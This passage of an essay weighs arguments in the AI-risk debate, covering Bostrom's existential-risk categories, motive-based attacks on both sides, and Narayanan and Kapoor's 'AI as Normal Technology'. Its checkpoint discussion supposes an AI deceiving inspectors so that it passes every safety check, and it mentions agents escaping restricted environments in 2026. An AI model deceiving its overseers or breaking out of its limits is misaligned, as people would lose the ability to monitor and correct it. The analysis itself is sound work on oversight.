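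| Torres | Essentially, anything that would prevent a posthuman utopia full of happy digital people | Adds utopia and digital people |
| Brennan | Extinction or a greatly curtailed future, such as the dictatorship in *1984* | Close, but the example is one that nobody would dispute |

Brennan's version is the most accurate. It is also the most flattering, because it leaves out that Bostrom counts a peaceful future without posthumans as a disaster.

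For the same reason, Grba's error barely weakens his criticism. He objects that Bostrom puts a fair and sustainable society that makes no great technological progress in the same category as a nuclear holocaust. The 2002 essay's "crunch" category does cover such a society. Grba would have been right to say that Bostrom's *classification* treats it as an existential disaster.

Grba's other statement does not survive the check. He writes that in *Superintelligence* Bostrom describes how a superintelligent program might take over the world but "does not explain how this superintelligence would emerge in the first place". The book has a chapter called "Paths to superintelligence", with sections on five routes:

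- Artificial intelligence: programmers write a system that learns, or imitate evolution on a computer.
- Whole brain emulation: engineers scan a brain in detail and run a copy of it as software.
- Biological cognition: people become more intelligent, for instance through the selection of embryos.
- Brain–computer interfaces: people connect their brains directly to machines.
- Networks and organisations: people and machines work together so well that the whole group becomes superintelligent.

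In a later chapter, Bostrom defines the rate of improvement as the effort put into improving the system divided by how hard the system is to improve. If an AI starts improving itself, the effort grows as the AI improves, and the result is an intelligence explosion unless the difficulty grows just as fast.

Grba could have engaged with Bostrom's chapter and objected that it doesn't show that any of the five routes will work. Bostrom gives no recipe, and argues that having several routes makes it more likely that one of them will succeed. That reasoning is open to attack because the routes are not independent, since a long war or an economic collapse could block them all. If they were independent and each had a 20 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

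Grba argues that a program built to pursue a fixed goal would have no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose. Bostrom agrees. In his example, the machine that turns the solar system into a calculator takes control only because more computers would help it solve its problem. Grba is therefore arguing against a strawman.

### Taking one sentence apart

A person who says "AI risk is a techno-utopian fantasy" could mean at least six things, and evidence could count for or against each of them.

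| Claim | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI will not become able to overpower humanity within thirty years. | AI systems that complete months of original research or engineering without help |
| If AI does become that capable, people will be able to stop it. | Systems that keep escaping their limits after developers have fixed the known weaknesses |
| Risk advocates expect technology to bring about an ideal society. | Advocates who want no superintelligence at all, or who expect war and oppression to outlast scarcity |
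| They worry only because they count people who do not exist yet. | The same worry among people who reject longtermism |
| They believe in the danger because the belief gives them hope or excitement. | Estimates that follow the evidence, including when it makes the advocates less important |
| Their warnings mainly help AI companies. | Companies that spend money to defeat the laws that the advocates propose |

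Only the claims about AI's abilities and human control are relevant to whether AI is dangerous. If the other four were false, risk advocates would look more sincere and less strange, but their forecasts could still be wrong.

The word "fantasy" is also hard to justify for someone who doubts the claims about both abilities and control. Catastrophe requires that AI becomes able to overpower people and that nobody stops it. Suppose a sceptic gives the first a 50 per cent chance and thinks people would succeed in stopping such an AI nine times out of ten. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 per cent, which many AI researchers have given as the risk of extinction. To call the danger a fantasy, the sceptic would have to be almost certain that AI won't become able to overpower people, or almost certain that people would stop it if it did.

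### The same fault among defenders

Defenders of the Singularity also explain their opponents' views instead of answering them. The longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey writes of a "pro-aging trance". In his view, people had to make their peace with ageing because they could do nothing about it, so they defend it with arguments they would never accept on another subject. One could easily extend this to the Singularity and say that critics laugh at Kurzweil because taking him seriously would force them to think about their own deaths.

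This explanation draws on *The Denial of Death* (1973), in which the anthropologist Ernest Becker argued that people build religions, nations and careers largely to avoid thinking about death. A defender of the Singularity can use his idea to say that critics are protecting their old comforts. A critic can even more easily call a plan to live forever a denial of death. Because the idea can be used against both sides, we can't use it to decide which is right.

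The experimental evidence for the theory is also doubtful. In a well-known 1994 experiment, Americans who had been thinking about their own death became more hostile to criticism of their country. In the Many Labs 4 project, 21 laboratories repeated the experiment with 2,220 participants and failed to reproduce the result.

Even a correct diagnosis of the critics' motives would not change their evidence. Volunteers gave Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 low marks, and those predictions would be no more accurate if the volunteers were afraid to die.

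Some defenders have responded with a similar acronym for the critics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post that traces the critics' views back to attacks on Calvinism, gives them an acronym whose letters stand for terms including "therapeutic", "traditionalist", "intersectional", "natalist" and "localist". *The Great Idolatry* argues for a similar ancestry at greater length. The acronym does not fit its main targets, since a natalist wants people to have more children and Torres has called for lower birth rates.

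### Critics who argue the substance

Several recent critics of AI risk and of the AGI race have argued without any of these substitutions. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Torben Swoboda and colleagues restated three objections common in the press as premises and conclusions. One is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Another, the argument from human frailty, is that the danger comes from people who misuse AI or make mistakes with it, not from AI itself. This may be true, but it gives someone who fears a catastrophe little reason to feel reassured, because people will presumably keep making mistakes.

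The remaining objection is that there will be many checkpoints on the way to a catastrophe where people could notice the problem and intervene. Its strength can be estimated, as a good objection's should be. If there are five checkpoints and each has an even chance of stopping a dangerous system, the system gets past all of them one time in 32, or about 3 per cent of the time. This assumes the checkpoints fail independently. If a system can deceive the inspectors at one checkpoint, the same trick may work at the others, and the chance of getting past all five could be close to 50 per cent. Both sides can look for evidence by studying how often separate safety measures fail together.

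The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They reject both utopian and dystopian pictures of AI, and they give their reasons. They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, and both from the slow process by which people change how they work. Factory owners had electric motors decades before they gained much from them, because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm and regulators are careful.

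Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a system can do from the power that people give it. A company can restrict a system's access, monitor it, and require a person to approve its important actions. If such measures work, nobody has to work out how to give a superintelligence the right values. They prefer policies that make society more resilient over policies that keep AI in the hands of a few companies, because they think concentration creates its own dangers.

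Narayanan and Kapoor's view can be tested against events. Programmers at AI companies have adopted AI much faster than factory owners adopted electricity, although software is an unusually easy place to start. The agents that broke out of their restricted environments in 2026 are a more serious problem for the argument about control. Developers found and fixed some of the weaknesses afterwards, as they do with other software, so the incidents do not settle the matter. Repeated escapes after such repairs would be strong evidence against the argument.

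The position paper *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) is more about science than danger. It describes six traps that make it harder for researchers to choose worthwhile goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes all six worse. In one, researchers seem to agree on a goal because they all use the term "AGI", but they define it in many different ways. In another, they call a system "general" and put off deciding what it is for. The paper recommends that researchers state specific goals, pursue several approaches, and involve more disciplines and communities.

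The request for specific goals resembles Gebru and Torres's call for "well-defined, well-scoped systems", and it doesn't depend on anyone's ancestry or beliefs about the afterlife. One scientific objection to it is that models trained on general text have turned out to be better at many specific jobs, including translation, than programs built only for those jobs. A researcher with a specific goal might therefore still choose a general system, and would then have to find a way to test it for that use.
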